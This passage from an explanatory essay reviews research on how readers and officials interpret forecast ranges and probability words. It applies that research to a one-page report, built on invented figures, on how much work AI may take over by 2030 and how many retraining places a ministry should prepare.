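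Anthropic's page is not always careful either. It says that the country's GDP "will grow" and that a larger share of the gains "might" go to owners of capital. "Will grow" sounds like a forecast, but GDP grows in every scenario only because they all assume that AI raises productivity and that there is no recession. The page also reports that around 10% of survey respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario, which a hasty reader could mistake for a 10% chance that it will happen.

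But the page is unusually open about criticism. Some economists who reviewed the draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. A ministry using the model would need to know about that disagreement, but it appears only in the notes at the end.

### What experiments show about readers

The IPCC gives certain words fixed meanings, so that "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% and "unlikely" means one below 33%. David Budescu and colleagues showed sentences from IPCC reports to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and asked what probability the writers had in mind. The answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when people could look up the official meanings in a table. When the sentence itself included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", the answers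 were closer to the intended meaning and people distinguished better between the terms. This pattern held in all 17 languages tested.

In three studies published in 2015, Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found that people differ in how they imagine the probabilities inside a numerical range. Some thought every value was equally likely, while others, especially those who were good with numbers, imagined roughly a bell curve, with the middle values most likely. Adding a best estimate led more people to imagine a bell curve, and a simple graph reduced the differences between readers. In later work, the same group found that people's existing opinions influenced the shape they imagined, so a range reported alone lets readers interpret it to fit their views.

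Readers can infer different probabilities from the ministry's range of 1% to 27%. Someone who thinks all values are equally likely would put the chance of losing more than 20% of tasks at 27%. Someone who assumes a bell curve with 95% of its probability inside the range would put it at about 18%. The officials who gave probabilities said 2% and 10%. A report has to print those probabilities if readers are meant to use them. A report that rejects probabilities, as the IPCC did in 2000, should state that the range does not indicate which values are more likely.

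In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty makes people trust officials less, as many officials worry it does. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, and varied how news items described the uncertainty in facts such as unemployment or immigration figures. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and their source fell only slightly, and mostly when the text described the uncertainty in words instead of giving a numerical range. The ranges were fairly narrow and concerned facts about the present, so people may not react as calmly to a 27-fold range for 2030.

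Most such experiments use students or the general public, and officials can respond differently. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, Valentina Bosetti and colleagues asked policymakers and negotiators how much they expected the world to warm by 2100, showed them climate models' forecasts, and asked again. The policymakers gave the models less weight than their own earlier opinions, but moved further towards the models when the display included each model's estimate as well as the overall range. European business students began with similar opinions but moved closer to the models, and the format made no difference to them, so a test on students alone would have missed its effect on policymakers.

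Officials may handle a probability well and still overlook the width of a range. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals descriptions of risky actions that stated the chances of success in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support the actions and more interested in gathering further information, which counts against the common fear that numbers make decision-makers reckless. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville (2023) found that officials and aid practitioners who read the results of development programmes paid too little attention to how wide the confidence intervals were, and reacted more strongly to good news than to bad.

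### Manski's argument and the need for one number

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that governments and researchers routinely offer "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on assumptions few people would believe if they saw them. Stronger assumptions give a more precise answer but a less credible one. One of Manski's examples is the US health-care reform of 2010. The Congressional Budget Office told Congress that the law would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, although the figure depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would respond.

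Manski's objection is practical as well as scientific. When officials know that an estimate is uncertain, they can wait for better data, or try different policies in different places and compare the results. If they see only a single number, they have no reason to do either, and they lose faith in the analysts when the number turns out to be wrong.

One argument for giving policymakers a single number instead of a range is that Parliament cannot vote to spend "between $1 billion and $27 billion". If the official estimate is a range, each side in a budget dispute will quote whichever end suits it, whereas one number from a neutral office gives everyone the same figure to argue about. Manski accepts that such agreed numbers help settle disputes, but points out that agreement doesn't make them accurate.

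Both sides have a point, and they would disagree less if the report separated the estimate from the budget. An honest estimate of how much work AI will take over is a range, but the ministry can still decide on a single figure for how much money to set aside. In the example, the programme that both officials preferred starts with room for 2% of tasks and expands if necessary. The ministry can ask for $2 billion now and a reserve of about $7 billion, which it may spend only if agreed conditions are met. A finance ministry may still object, with some reason, that departments tend to find a use for any reserve.

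Budget offices already give policymakers a single number along with a measure of how far to rely on it. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility publishes a central forecast of government borrowing, which the Treasury uses for its plans, and the estimated chance that the government will meet its own borrowing rules. In March 2025 that chance was only slightly better than even.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, another reason decision-makers often ignore forecasts is that knowing an event has a 20% chance gives them little idea whether anything they do would change it. The RAND researchers recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how the outlook would differ under another investment plan. GO-Science similarly suggests that policy teams ask what each scenario would mean for their own area.

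### A one-page report for the ministry

The evidence suggests a page with six entries. The table fills them in for the ministry's invented country of 10 million workers.

| Entry | What the ministry writes |
|---|---|
| Question | How much of the work that people do now will AI have taken over by the start of 2030, and how many retraining places should we prepare? |
| Results and their conditions | If AI can help with 20% of tasks, people use it for a fifth of them, half of that use replaces workers, and one new task appears for every two automated, AI takes over the work of 100,000 people. If AI can help with 30%, people use it for two fifths, three quarters of use replaces workers, and one new task appears for every four, the figure is 675,000. If AI can help with 50%, people use it for three fifths, nine tenths of use replaces workers, and no new tasks appear, it is 2.7 million. Many of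 these people would move to other work. The number out of work in 2030 would be about 10,000, 80,000 or 810,000. |
| What drives the range | How much people use AI (33% of the gap between the lowest and highest results), what AI can do (28%), how many new tasks appear (21%) and how often AI replaces workers (18%). If new tasks could nearly keep pace with automation, as they did after the war, they would matter most. |
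| What the model leaves out | Shops and other businesses losing customers as people lose their jobs, which could raise 80,000 out of work to about 114,000. Robots doing physical work, which would add to the losses. Any new government policy. |
| Decision, and what would change it | Prepare 200,000 places now for $2 billion and expand if needed. We would choose differently if adding places later cost more than about $2.8 billion per 100,000, or if keeping colleges on standby cost more than about $2 billion. |
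| What to watch | The share of suitable work that people do with AI, from one survey with unchanged wording. We expect about 15% in mid-2028 on the slowest path and 24% on the middle one. If it passes 20%, we will sign contracts for up to 500,000 more places, and pay for most of them only when office workers' benefit claims rise. |

Each result is in the same sentence as its conditions, so a journalist who copies the sentence copies the conditions too. This makes the second entry long, and an editor will want to shorten it to "between 100,000 and 2.7 million". The ministry should resist, because that phrase on its own allows every misreading described above. Dropping the percentages in the third entry is a better way to save space.

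The second entry also reports the work that AI takes over separately from the number of people left unemployed. The two differ by a factor of three to ten, and confusing them is the most likely mistake with this model. The fifth entry gives the break-even values because people who disagree about the future can still check them against quotes from colleges.

The table omits probabilities because the ministry's officials disagree about them. If the ministry decides to include them, it should print both officials' sets and put the numbers next to any words such as "unlikely", as Budescu's results suggest.

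The ministry should also write its own headline, because otherwise someone else will. "Ministry to prepare 200,000 retraining places and review in 2028" describes the decision and is true in every scenario. "AI could take the work of 2.7 million people" is also accurate, in the sense that Euronews' headline was, but it would probably become the only thing most people knew about the model.

The experiments tested single features, mostly with people who had no decision to make, and nobody appears to have tested a whole page like this. Before publishing, the ministry could give the page to about twenty officials who had no part in the modelling and ask them which scenario the ministry expects, how many people will be unemployed in 2030, and what would make the ministry add more places. The right answer to the first question is that the ministry has not said. If several officials name the middle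 scenario, the page needs rewriting before it reaches the minister.
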